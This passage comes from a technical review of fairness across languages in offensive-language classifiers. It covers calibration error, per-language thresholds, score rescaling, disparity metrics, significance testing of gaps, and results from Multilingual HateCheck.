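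where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the number of all answers.

For *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the large version of XLM-R only on English examples and measured its expected calibration error (ECE), in percentage points, in other languages.

| Task | English | Average of other languages | Worst language |
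|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence implies another (XNLI) | 7.3 | 13.3 | 19.1 (Swahili) |
| Choosing a cause or effect (XCOPA) | 14.5 | 20.1 | 29.3 (Swahili) |
| Rating product reviews (MARC) | 7.2 | 9.7 | 13.5 (Chinese) |
| Recognising paraphrases (PAWS-X) | 1.9 | 4.3 | 5.9 (Japanese) |

On XNLI, the calibration error (ECE) was larger in languages with less pretraining text (a correlation of −0.80), with grammar less like that of English (−0.88) and with fewer subword tokens in common with English (−0.85). XLM-R is also less accurate in largely the same languages. A zero-shot classifier of offensive language probably has the same weakness, but the study doesn't test this. ECE also doesn't show the direction of the error, so a high value in Swahili could mean too many flags or too few.

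Training on labelled data in every language may help a single threshold treat languages more evenly. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, took 1,000 requests to a voice assistant in 51 languages and accepted an answer only if the model's confidence was at least 0.9. Among requests that a model classified correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold more often. The gap averaged 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points for three commercial systems from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, but only 1.8 points for an XLM-R base model fine-tuned on all the languages. However, XLM-R was wrong in up to 13.9% of the answers it was confident about (in Khmer), compared with at most 8.2% for the commercial systems. The systems differ in much more than their training languages, so the comparison can't show what made XLM-R more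 even.

### A threshold for each language

The most direct remedy is to choose a target false-positive rate and find the threshold that produces it in each language:

1. Collect harmless posts in the language, ideally from the platform where the classifier will run.
2. Score them all.
3. Set the threshold so that only the target share, say 5%, score at or above it. With 1,000 harmless posts, 50 of them would be at or above the threshold.
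4. For every new post, identify the language and apply that language's threshold.

As a formula, the threshold for language l and target rate α is

τ_l = Quantile_(1−α)(scores of harmless posts in l).

*Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) applies this rule to detectors of machine-written text and compares it with a global threshold, calculated from the pooled text of all languages. A global threshold can have a false-positive rate of 5% overall but 15% in one language.

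This method needs no offensive posts, which are the hardest to find. But it uses a random sample of posts in place of harmless ones, and some of that sample may be offensive. If 3% of the sample is offensive and nearly all of it scores high, a threshold that flags 5% of the sample flags only about 2% of the harmless posts and misses more abuse than the developer intended.

The true false-positive rate also depends on how many harmless posts are used to set the threshold. With a target of 5%, it will usually be somewhere between 2% and 10% if 100 posts are used, and between about 4% and 6% if 1,000 are used.

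In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Vangala (2026) sorted news articles and tweets in African languages with simple word-based classifiers and sent uncertain cases to a person. They set thresholds so that the labels the classifier had not ruled out would include the correct one 90% of the time. With one threshold for all languages, the rate was 90% overall but 77.5% in Somali news. Separate thresholds brought every language to between 89% and 91%. They recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples per language, though published estimates of how many are enough seem to conflict.

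Yao and colleagues set thresholds from 83 labels per language, aiming for errors in at most 5% of accepted answers. On new requests, 17 of the 51 languages exceeded that limit. This is compatible with Vangala and Vangala's results, which are averages over 30 random samples. With 100 labels, the rate had a standard deviation of about three points across samples. A threshold that is right on average will be too lenient about half the time, so developers who must stay within a limit have to aim for a stricter one or collect more labels.

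The reference posts must also resemble the posts the classifier will label. When Vangala and Vangala set thresholds on one official part of a tweet dataset and tested them on another, the rate in Moroccan Arabic was 79.8%, compared with 90% on random splits of the same tweets.

Setting a separate threshold for each language can't correct confidence scores that rank right and wrong answers poorly. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 LLM-based classifiers on tasks in 14 languages. A threshold that gave 95% accuracy on accepted answers in English gave 90% in Tamil. New thresholds, set with 500 labels per language, restored accuracy to about 95% on average. But the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil, with an AUC of 85.3 on a 100-point scale against 89.5 in English. To reach 95% accuracy in Tamil, the models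 could accept only 60% of their answers, compared with 85% in English. On a moderation team, Tamil-speaking reviewers would have to check the other 40%.

If a classifier has the same false-positive rate in two languages but is worse at ranking abusive posts above other posts in one of them, it misses more abuse in that language.

### Rescaling the scores

A developer can change the scores instead of the threshold. Temperature scaling divides the classification layer's outputs by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. The developer chooses the T that makes the correct labels in a held-out set most probable, without changing the rest of the model. A T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, which reduces overconfidence.

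On XNLI, a temperature T fitted to English labels lowered XLM-R's average ECE in the other languages from 13.3 to 6.7, and a T fitted to each language's own labels lowered it to 5.4. Ahuja and colleagues also added label smoothing, which trains the model to give the correct label slightly less than 100% probability, and the error fell to 4.9 with English labels and 4.1 with each language's own. On XCOPA, temperature scaling alone lowered ECE only from 20.1 to 16.0, while label smoothing alone lowered it to 5.5.

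A calibration temperature fitted to English data doesn't always suit other languages. In experiments by Du and colleagues, it made the models underconfident in those languages by 2.1 points. Fitting a separate temperature to 500 labeled examples in each language lowered the expected calibration error from 4.1 to 2.9.

Temperature scaling can't repair the shift between languages A and B, however. With two classes, a post scores at least 0.5 whenever its logit is zero or higher, and dividing by T never turns a positive logit into a negative one. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would make exactly the same decisions as before. Correcting a shift takes a second constant, b:

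p = 1 / (1 + e^−(logit / T + b)).

Setting T = 1 and b = −2.2 for language B would reproduce the scores of language A. To fit both constants, a developer needs labelled harmless and offensive posts in each language, in realistic proportions. Adjusting b and T doesn't change how posts are ranked within a language, as long as T is positive. Even perfectly calibrated scores can still produce different false-positive rates if offensive posts are more common in one language than in the other.

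### Subtracting a baseline

A third method estimates the shift from harmless text alone. Meta's researchers used it for OmniTOX, a toxicity classifier meant to cover 1,600 languages, which Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) describe in *Omnilingual MT*. OmniTOX puts a small classifier on top of a multilingual encoder that stays unchanged. The team used it to check whether translation software adds toxicity to a text:

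1. They scored BOUQuET, a collection of professionally written harmless sentences, and calculated the average logit μ_l for each language.
2. They subtracted this baseline from the logit z of every text, giving z − μ_l.
3. They subtracted the adjusted logit of the source text from that of its translation. The result, Δ, measures added toxicity.
4. For each pair of source and target languages, they set a threshold at the 95th percentile of Δ on BOUQuET, for a false-positive rate of about 5%.
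5. They flagged a translation if Δ was above the threshold and the translation's own score was above 0.20.

Classifying single posts requires only the first two steps and a threshold. In the invented example, the average logit for harmless posts is −2.85 in language A and −0.67 in language B. After subtracting each language's average from its posts' logits, a single threshold of 2.1 catches four of the five offensive posts in each language and flags no harmless ones.

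This works so well because the scores in A and B differ only by a constant. If they were also more spread out in B, the same threshold would still flag more harmless posts there. The separate thresholds in step 4 deal with that problem, but step 5 partly brings back the original one because it uses the unadjusted score. A score of 0.20 is a logit of −1.4, so a translation has to rise 1.6 above the baseline to pass in a language with a baseline of −3, and 4.6 in a language with a baseline of −6. Alastruey and colleagues added this condition to avoid flagging trivial changes in texts with very low scores, but it makes OmniTOX less sensitive in languages where all scores are low.

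Most of the 1,600 languages also have no baseline, because BOUQuET covered only 207 when the team ran this experiment. If either language in a pair was missing, the team used unadjusted logits for both and a global threshold, so the languages with the least data got no correction. The team could measure OmniTOX's ranking in only 30 languages. Its AUC there averaged 0.86 but ranged from 0.66 to 0.97, and a baseline can't do much about the poor ranking in the lowest-scoring language.

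The reference text also limits the method. Carefully written sentences contain little slang or friendly swearing, so harmless posts on a real platform will probably score above the baseline. Machine-translating English reference text is cheaper but risky. Du and colleagues found that models answered LLM-translated questions more accurately than human translations of the same questions in all 23 comparisons, which suggests that models find LLM-translated text unusually easy.

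### Unidentified and mixed languages

All these corrections require knowing a post's language, and language identification errors are especially common for rare languages. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) gives the example of 100 billion web documents, of which 10,000 are in a rare language. A language identifier that finds 99% of those and mislabels 0.01% of the others as the rare language would return 9,900 correct documents and 10 million wrong ones. On a platform, a threshold meant for the rare language would then apply mostly to posts in other languages.

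Mixed-language posts have no single correct threshold. Suppose "stop being so bewakoof" scores 0.6, and the thresholds are 0.4 for English and 0.8 for Hindi. The system flags the post if the language identifier labels it English, but not if it labels it Hindi. Setting separate thresholds for mixed posts would require reference text for every common combination of languages.

Translating everything into English before scoring avoids the need for a separate threshold for each language. In Yao and colleagues' voice-assistant experiment, translation reduced English's advantage at a threshold of 0.9 from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4 points. But when each language had its own threshold, set for a 5% error rate, the systems still accepted 7 to 14 percentage points more of the English requests than of the translated ones. Requests such as "what's the time" are also easier to translate than insults.

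## How disparity between languages is measured

Changing an encoder, adding training data or moving a threshold changes how a classifier's errors are distributed across languages. To find out whether performance has become more even, researchers calculate the same score for each language and combine the scores into a single measure of disparity. Many such measures exist, and they can rank the same classifiers differently. Most of them also show a disparity where none exists if the test has too few posts per language.

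### Gap, standard deviation and sum of differences

Let s_l be the score in language l (macro-F1, for example), K the number of languages and s̄ the average score. The usual measures of spread are

gap = max_l s_l − min_l s_l

standard deviation = √[(1/K) Σ_l (s_l − s̄)²]

sum of differences = Σ_l |s_l − s̄|

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The sum of differences comes from *Model and Evaluation* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023), which applies it to macro-F1.

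Suppose one classifier scores 85 in nine languages and 65 in a tenth, while another scores 89 in five languages and 77 in the other five. Both average 83 with a standard deviation of 6. The gap between the best and worst languages is larger for the first classifier (20 versus 12), but the sum of absolute differences from the average is larger for the second (60 versus 36). The two measures disagree because the gap depends only on the two extreme languages, while the sum includes every language and gives no extra weight to one that falls far behind.

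The sum also grows with the number of languages, K, so it can't be compared between studies unless it is divided by K. Most of the values Lin and colleagues publish are averages of this kind. They fine-tuned mBERT on hate speech datasets in English, Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. With a separate model for each language, the scores differed from their mean by 6.5 points on average. This average rose to 8.1 with one model for all five languages, mostly because the Portuguese score fell from 65.5 to 54.8.

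The 14-language experiments in *When Does Hate Transfer?* show how the measures behave on a larger set of scores. The table summarises the fine-tuned LLaMA models' macro-F1 scores on a 100-point scale.

| Training data | Average | Worst language | Gap | Standard deviation | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each language separately | 85.0 | 75 | 21 | 6.7 | 82 |
| All languages pooled | 81.6 | 62 | 36 | 12.6 | 163 |
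| Equal amounts of each language | 82.4 | 63 | 33 | 10.6 | 131 |
| Clusters of languages | 87.9 | 75 | 22 | 7.0 | 87 |

Pooling is worse than separate training on every measure. Compared with separate training, cluster training raised the score in 12 languages and lowered it in none, yet all three measures of spread got slightly worse. English rose from 96 to 97 while Korean stayed at 75, so the gap grew by a point. On measures of spread, an improvement for a well-served language counts as a loss of fairness, and a developer could improve all three by making the classifier worse in English.

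This problem is most obvious when fairness is defined only as equality. Rust and Søgaard (2023), in *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence*, call a model linguistically fair if its loss, a measure of its errors, is the same in every language. They point out that a model answering at random meets this condition.

A gap in percentage points also doesn't show relative differences. False-positive rates of 1% and 3% have the same gap as rates of 20% and 22%, but in the first case a harmless post is three times as likely to be flagged in one language as in the other. Some software therefore reports the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest. This ratio depends on whether one counts errors or correct decisions. Error rates of 1% and 3% have a ratio of 3, while the matching rates of correct decisions, 99% and 97%, have a ratio of 1.02.

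### The score of the worst-served language

Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, ask which of two models a researcher should prefer if model A is better in ten languages, model B is better in three, and they tie in two. If one model were at least as good in every language, the choice would be easy. When neither is, researchers usually pick the model with the higher average, and seldom explain why. Choudhury and Deshpande propose choosing the model whose worst language has the highest score:

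choose the model with the largest min_l s_l.

One way to compare multilingual models is by their lowest score in any language, an idea taken from the philosopher John Rawls and supported by a theorem from economics. The theorem assumes that a model is better if it does at least as well in every language. It also assumes a "least difference" principle: if two models differ in only two languages, and one model's scores in those languages both lie between the other's, the model with the closer scores is better. With some technical conditions, such as treating all languages alike, these assumptions imply that the best model is one with the highest minimum score.

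Most of the disagreement is about the least difference principle. If model A scores 60 and 90 in two languages and model B scores 62 and 70, the principle ranks B higher, even though B gains 2 points in one language and loses 20 in the other. Anyone who thinks that loss is too large has to reject the principle, and the theorem then no longer applies.

Choudhury and Deshpande also give a reason to maximise the minimum score across languages that doesn't depend on a preference for equality. Computing an average requires weights, and a developer may not know how much each language will be used after launch. In the worst case, all the use is in the language the model handles worst, and maximising the minimum score gives the best result there.

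Choosing the model with the highest minimum score across languages, rather than the highest average, can change which model wins. On XTREME, a benchmark of nine tasks in many languages, XLM-R had the highest average on every task, but MMTE, an encoder taken from a translation system, had the highest minimum on three. In part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on), XLM-R averaged 72.6 and MMTE 72.3, but their lowest scores were 15.9 and 43.1, so MMTE is clearly the safer choice. In recognising names, the minimums were 1.3 for XLM-R and 3.9 for MMTE. Both models are useless in their worst language, and choosing MMTE would give up seven points of average score to raise the minimum by 2.6. Choudhury and Deshpande advise examining such outliers first and deciding whether the test in that language is reliable enough to count.

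The lowest score across languages doesn't change when only the other languages improve. In the 14-language results, it is 75 with both separate and cluster training. Choudhury and Deshpande suggest breaking ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on, a rule known as lex-min. The second-lowest score is 75 with separate training and 78 with cluster training, so lex-min ranks cluster training higher, as it should, since no language scores lower with it.

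Rust and Søgaard credit their zero-variance definition to Choudhury and Deshpande, but the earlier paper supports equal accuracy only as a long-term goal. It warns that insisting on equal accuracy now could lead researchers to choose a worse model, because languages have such unequal training data.

The minimum and the measures of spread count each language once, however many people speak it. They also depend on which languages the researcher tests. Adding a language can lower the minimum or widen the gap, but it can never raise the minimum or narrow the gap, so a classifier tested in 30 languages tends to look less fair than one tested in five.

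### Adjusting for harder tests

A language can have a low score because its test is hard. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, try to correct for this by comparing each score with what other models achieve. They describe the score of model m in language l on task t as

s = μ + α_l + β_t + u_m + ε,

where μ is an overall level, α_l and β_t are the effects of the language and the task, u_m is the effect of the model, and ε is whatever remains. The "performance potential" leaves out the last two terms:

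PP = μ + α_l + β_t.

It estimates what a typical model would score on that task in that language. The performance realisation ratio is the actual score divided by this estimate:

PRR = s / PP.

A ratio of 1.1 means the model scored 10% above the estimate. To measure disparity, Hu and colleagues divide the standard deviation of a model's ratios by their mean, which gives the coefficient of variation. A low value means the model's ratios are similar across languages.

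The method was tested on 1,364 published scores from 13 models and model variants on 11 datasets. Haitian Creole ranked among the ten best-served languages by raw average, but only one dataset included it, and that dataset was easy. After the adjustment, it fell to 34th. The fine-tuned mBERT had lower scores overall than GPT-4 but also less disparity across languages, so higher overall scores don't always come with less disparity.

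The 14-language study allows a small calculation of the same kind, because its team also fine-tuned two Gemma models on each language. The study has only one dataset per language, so the potential is roughly the average score of the three models.

| | LLaMA's score | Average of three models | Realisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 78 | 76.0 | 1.03 |
| Korean | 75 | 77.3 | 0.97 |
| Chinese | 75 | 81.0 | 0.93 |

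LLaMA's scores in Malay and Chinese are similar, but the other two models did much better than LLaMA in Chinese, while Malay was difficult for all three. A developer could probably improve the Chinese result by changing the model. The problem in Malay is more likely to be in the dataset or the training data.

The ratio's main weakness is that it uses the performance of current models as the standard. Gemma-4-4B scores 97 in English and 78 in Bengali, yet by this measure it performs almost equally across languages, with a coefficient of variation of only 1.2%, compared with 3.1% for LLaMA. The low Bengali score counts as normal because the other models also do badly in Bengali, but the classifier is still less reliable for people reporting abuse in that language.

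The formula also assumes that, apart from the general effect of the language, a task is equally hard in every language. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification and that their data violate some of the method's statistical assumptions, though their rankings changed little when they removed outliers.

### Equal false-positive and miss rates

Equalised odds is a fairness condition on error rates. A classifier meets it in languages A and B if

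f_A = f_B and m_A = m_B,

where f is the false-positive rate and m the miss rate. With more languages, researchers can report one gap for false positives and another for misses. Unlike F1, neither rate depends on prevalence, so a gap in F1 can appear even when the odds are equal, as in the invented example near the start (0.85 in one language, 0.24 in the other).

Both the false-positive rate and the miss rate are necessary, because a classifier that never flags anything has a perfect false-positive rate. Sabadin and colleagues ran a simple keyword filter on test cases in 11 languages. The filter's Hindi words were in Devanagari script, but the Hindi test cases were in Latin letters, so it flagged 0% of the harmless cases and missed 100% of the hateful ones. If only false positives had been reported, Hindi would have ranked as the best-treated language.

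Lin and colleagues describe a similar result as "false fairness". After they applied Sent-Debias, a method for removing bias from an encoder, their measure of how much false-positive rates differed between authors' age groups fell from 0.028 to 0.006 in Spanish. But the classifier had become more even by ceasing to detect hate speech. Its accuracy was 60.2%, about what it would get by labelling every Spanish tweet harmless, and its AUC was slightly below chance.

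Equalised odds also doesn't show how high the error rates are. A classifier that misses 90% of abuse in every language still meets the requirement for equal true positive rates. Because true and false positive rates both change with the threshold, researchers comparing languages have to state which threshold or thresholds they used.

### Why precision and error rates conflict

A moderation team might want a classifier to have the same precision in every language, so that the same share of flagged posts is actually abusive. It might also want equal false-positive and miss rates. When abuse is more common in some languages than others, an imperfect classifier usually can't meet all three goals.

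To see why, let q be precision and π prevalence. Of all posts, the classifier flags a share (1 − π)f that are harmless and a share π(1 − m) that are offensive. The ratio between these shares depends only on precision:

(1 − π)f / [π(1 − m)] = (1 − q) / q.

Solving for f gives

f = [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − q) / q] × (1 − m).

If two languages have the same q and m, the last two factors are equal, so their false-positive rates are proportional to π / (1 − π).

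Suppose two languages have the prevalences that Tonneau and colleagues found in India (1.7%) and Kenya (0.2%), and a classifier has 50% precision and a 40% miss rate in both.

| | Language with 1.7% hate speech | Language with 0.2% hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts among 100,000 | 1,700 | 200 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 1,020 | 120 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 1,020 | 120 |
| False-positive rate | 1.04% | 0.12% |

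A harmless post in the first language is almost nine times as likely to be flagged as one in the second. To remove this difference, the developer could allow a false-positive rate of 1.04% in the second language too. Precision there would drop from 50% to about 10%, and moderators would spend most of their time on harmless posts. Alternatively, the developer could keep precision at 50% in both languages and lower the false-positive rate in the first to 0.12%. The classifier would then miss 93% of the hate speech in that language.

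The conflict disappears if prevalence is the same in both languages, if the classifier flags no harmless posts, or if it catches no hate speech, which would make it useless. Better classifiers make the conflict less harmful because all their error rates are lower, but the ratio of almost nine stays the same as long as precision and miss rates are equal across the two languages and there are any false positives.

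Rust and Søgaard note that fairness measures based on precision, recall and calibration are mutually exclusive, and they set calibration aside. Which measure matters most for moderation depends on what happens after a post is flagged. If the platform removes flagged posts automatically, unequal false-positive rates mean that speakers of some languages have a larger share of their harmless posts removed. If a person reviews every flag, low precision mainly wastes reviewers' time, and unequal rates of missed offensive posts may matter more.

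### Gaps that appear by chance

Suppose a classifier has an error rate of exactly 10% in each of ten languages, and a researcher tests it on 100 cases per language. The measured rates will vary with the choice of cases. The standard deviation of each is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 0.03,

or 3 percentage points. Among ten such rates, the highest exceeds the lowest by about 3.08 standard deviations on average, so the expected gap is about 9.2 points even though the classifier serves all ten languages equally well.

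Sabadin and colleagues simulated this situation for different numbers of languages and cases. The table shows the expected gap, in percentage points, when the true error rate is 10% in every language.

| Languages compared | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
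| 20 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Even if a classifier is equally accurate in every language, its highest and lowest scores will usually differ by chance, because each language is tested on a limited number of cases. Halving this chance gap takes four times as many cases per language. The chance gap also widens as more languages are tested, so a gap from a 20-language test isn't comparable with one from a five-language test.

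*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six ways of summarising differences between groups, including the gap, the ratio and the variance, and found that all of them overstated the true differences. In one simulation, about 5,000 people were divided equally into between 5 and 150 groups. The overstatement grew as the number of groups increased and each group became smaller. A classifier could therefore look less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age groups even if its true performance varied equally across both.

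The variance has a simple correction. Using K − 1 instead of K in its formula, the expected value of the measured variance is

measured variance = true variance + (1/K) Σ_l σ_l²,

where σ_l² is the sampling variance in language l. For an error rate e_l measured on n_l cases, it is about e_l(1 − e_l) / n_l. Lum and colleagues subtract the average of these terms from the measured variance and replace any negative result with zero. In the ten-language example, the measured variance averages 9 squared points and the correction is also about 9, which leaves nothing.

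For separate training in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, the correction changes little. The test sets range from 230 posts (Persian) to 1,038 (English). The measured variance of the 14 macro-F1 scores is 48.6. The average sampling variance is about 2.5 if macro-F1 varies about as much as accuracy does, which is a reasonable approximation here. The choice of test posts therefore accounts for only about 5% of the measured variance. The differences between the scores are mostly real, though they could come from the datasets rather than the languages.

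The one-point increase in the gap after cluster training is too small to interpret. The Korean test has 300 posts, so a score of 75 has a margin of error of about five points. The study's margins are under one point, but they measure how much the score varied between five training runs, not how much it would change with different test posts.

### Testing whether a gap is real

Researchers often use a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty of a measured gap between languages. They draw a new sample of the same size from the test posts in each language, with replacement, so some posts appear more than once and others not at all. They recalculate the gap, repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the gaps as a confidence interval.

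This doesn't work for the gap, because a maximum minus a minimum can't be negative, so the interval will hardly ever include zero, even if there is no true difference. Resampling also adds noise to rates that are already noisy. In the ten-language example, the average gap in the resampled data would be about 13 points, although the true gap is zero. When Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages, the 95% interval never included a true gap of zero, and it included a true gap of 10 points only 64% to 76% of the time.

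The bootstrap causes trouble for the corrected variance too. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with an average of 50 people each. When all groups had the same true performance, the 95% interval for the corrected variance never contained the true value. Resampling roughly doubles the sampling variance, so they subtract about twice as much from each resampled result:

correction for one language = e(1 − e) × (2/n − 1/n²),

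where e is the error rate in the resampled data. With this "double correction", the intervals contained the true value in 93% to 99.7% of simulations.

For the gap, Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which measures how large a gap would arise if language made no difference:

1. Record whether the classifier was right or wrong on each test case.
2. Shuffle these outcomes across languages, keeping the number of cases in each language the same.
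3. Calculate the gap in the shuffled data.
4. Repeat the shuffle thousands of times. The average is the gap to expect by chance, and the p-value is the share of shuffled gaps at least as large as the real one.

To compare false-positive rates, the test uses only harmless cases. To compare miss rates, it uses only offensive ones.

Similar cases need to be shuffled together. In the tests that Sabadin and colleagues used, many sentences came from the same template with a different group's name filled in, and a classifier tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. The implicitly hateful cases came from only about 20 templates per language. Shuffling whole templates made the expected gap about 1.7 times as large as it would be for independent cases. Several posts by one author or from one conversation cause the same problem.

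The table shows their results for the XLM-R toxicity classifier from the section on thresholds and for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, an LLM that screens requests to other LLMs.

| Classifier and error | Observed gap | Expected by chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, harmless cases flagged | 22.6 | 10.1 | below 0.001 |
| XLM-R, hateful cases missed | 35.7 | 23.3 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3Guard, harmless cases flagged | 11.2 | 11.6 | 0.52 |
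| Qwen3Guard, hateful cases missed | 68.6 | 23.5 | below 0.001 |

Qwen3Guard's 11-point difference in false positives is no larger than chance would produce, but its difference in missed hate is far too large to be chance. For XLM-R, both gaps are probably real, though chance could account for much of the 35.7-point gap in misses.

A significant result shows that the classifier's error rate differs between at least some of the languages, but it doesn't prove that the language with the highest measured rate is the worst. If the true error rate were 10% in each of ten languages, and each were tested on 100 cases, the highest measured rate would average nearly 15%. Sabadin and colleagues recommend publishing the worst language's rate with a confidence interval, but an ordinary interval doesn't account for having picked that language because its rate was high. Testing the language again on new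 posts would remove this bias.

### How many cases a test needs

Sabadin and colleagues estimate that if the usual error rate is 10%, a test needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language with a rate of 20%, and about 800 to have the same chance of detecting one with a rate of 15%. These estimates assume that the cases are independent, and they change little as the number of languages tested rises from five to 20.

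Sample size requirements apply to each type of error separately. Comparing miss rates requires 200 offensive posts per language, but the Danish test set in OffensEval 2020 had only 41. Tonneau and colleagues found that an average of 0.7% of Twitter posts were hateful. At that rate, a random sample would need nearly 29,000 posts to include 200 hateful ones. At 0.2%, it would need 100,000.

In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) show that an error rate can be based on far fewer examples than the test set contains. They audited MTikGuard, a published classifier that flags harmful TikTok videos using their images, speech and on-screen text, by rebuilding it and testing it on 790 clips. They could calculate the false-positive rate from only the 200 clips that were harmless.

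| Language of the clip | Harmless clips | False-positive rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 142 | 9.9% | 6.0% to 15.9% |
| English | 46 | 8.7% | 3.4% to 20.3% |
| Not identified | 12 | 16.7% | 4.7% to 44.8% |

The 8.0-point gap is between clips with no identified language, where the classifier wrongly flagged two of 12, and clips in English, where it wrongly flagged four of 46. If it had wrongly flagged one fewer of the 12, that group would have had the lowest rate of the three. By a rough calculation, groups of these sizes would show an average gap of about 9 points even if they all had the same true rate of 10%.

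Subasi and Chudziak used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a difference at least as extreme as the observed one would be if the groups had the same true rate. This probability, the p-value, was 0.59. They also compared every pair of groups. Because testing many pairs makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance, they applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. No corrected p-value was below 0.44.

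This result doesn't show that the classifier is fair. Subasi and Chudziak estimate that the test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed. The true false-positive rate for clips with no identified language would have had to be around 45% to 50% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference.

Vietnamese and English did differ at an earlier step, in how much of each clip's text the classifier reads. This comparison could use clips of every type, not only harmless ones. The classifier reads at most 64 subword tokens per clip, and its tokenizer splits Vietnamese into more tokens per character than English. As a result, the typical Vietnamese clip kept 57% of its text, while the typical English clip kept 76%. After the Holm correction, the p-value for this difference was 0.042, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Nobody has tested whether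 the lost text changes any of the classifier's decisions, because that would require retraining it with a higher token limit.

### How often researchers check

*Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a systematic review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 studies of hate speech detection published between 2017 and 2025. Only 20 of the studies (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, though those published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones. Such an analysis can concern gender or ethnicity within a single language, so the share that compared languages is probably lower.

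In 2022, Lum and colleagues found that two toolkits able to compare many groups, Microsoft's Fairlearn and LinkedIn's LiFT, gave no measure of uncertainty for their disparity figures. Many multilingual benchmarks publish only each model's average score across languages. Hu and colleagues say this kept them from using a more realistic statistical model that allows a task to be harder in some languages than in others.

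## Tests built from short hand-written cases

Collections of real posts differ between languages in their subjects, insults and labels, which makes them hard to compare. Some researchers therefore write the test posts themselves and group them into functional tests. Each functional test is a set of short cases that checks one ability, such as recognising that someone who quotes an insult to condemn it is not insulting anyone. Most of this work builds on HateCheck, an English set of 3,728 cases from 2021.

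### How Multilingual HateCheck works

*Multilingual HateCheck* extends the English set to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Its 36,582 cases cover 34 abilities. No language has all 34, because some tests check spelling tricks that only work in Arabic or Mandarin. Mandarin has 25 tests and every other language has 27.

One native speaker per language wrote the cases, and all ten had studied or labelled hate speech before. They started from the English cases but adapted them freely so that idioms and slurs would sound natural. Templates produced 88.6% of the cases. "I hate [group]", for example, yields one case for each of seven protected groups. Women appear in all ten languages, while lower castes appear only in Hindi. German templates also have to specify grammatical forms, since "the Jew" is "der Jude" as a subject and "den Juden" as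 an object.

About 70% of the cases are hateful, and the rest are harmless contrast cases that resemble hate. The table gives some examples in translation.

| Test | Example | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit hate | "Any insect's life is worth more than a woman's" (Polish) | Hateful |
| Neutral mention of a group | "I live with two trans people" (Mandarin) | Harmless |
| Negated hate | "I don't hate Black people" (French) | Harmless |
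| Counter-speech | A remark that calling people by a certain slur is wrong (Hindi) | Harmless |
| Abuse of an individual | "I hate you" (Polish) | Harmless |

The last example counts as harmless because it attacks no protected group. A classifier for offensive language might be right to flag it, so the classifier's score on these cases should be treated separately.

Three native-speaking annotators checked each case. At least two of the three rejected the writer's label on 0.7% of the Italian cases, 11.5% of the Mandarin and 21.2% of the French. The team kept these cases because its language experts found that the annotators had mostly failed to follow the guidelines, for instance by labelling abuse of individuals as hate speech. Even so, a classifier's French score partly depends on agreeing with one writer about labels that most of the annotators rejected.

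### One model's errors in ten languages

To try out the tests, the team fine-tuned XLM-T, the tweet-trained version of XLM-R, on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese data, and tested it zero-shot on the other seven languages. The table shows F1 on a 100-point scale for five languages. The last two columns are estimated from the F1 scores, assuming that 70% of the cases in each language are hateful.

| Language | F1, hateful cases | F1, harmless cases | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
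|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 78.5 | 37.7 | 68% | 16% |
| Arabic | 79.1 | 39.8 | 66% | 16% |
| Polish | 76.1 | 56.4 | 34% | 30% |
| Spanish | 79.9 | 59.1 | 36% | 23% |
| Mandarin | 81.8 | 61.1 | 36% | 20% |

Across all ten languages, F1 on hateful cases varied by under 8 points, from 76.1 in Polish to 83.5 in Portuguese, while F1 on harmless cases varied by about 23 points. The even scores on hateful cases are less reassuring than they look, because the set has so many hateful cases that flagging everything would score about 82 on them, more than the model scored in most languages.

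Results for single tests show where the errors come from. The figures below are the percentage of cases that the model labelled correctly.

| Test | Arabic | Hindi | Italian | Mandarin | Polish | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group (harmless) | 44.3 | 49.3 | 83.6 | 80.0 | 88.6 | 68.6 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate (harmless) | 10.3 | 17.1 | 37.9 | 43.9 | 61.4 | 40.9 |
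| Hate expressed with a slur (hateful) | 76.9 | 64.4 | 52.1 | 70.7 | 51.1 | 43.3 |

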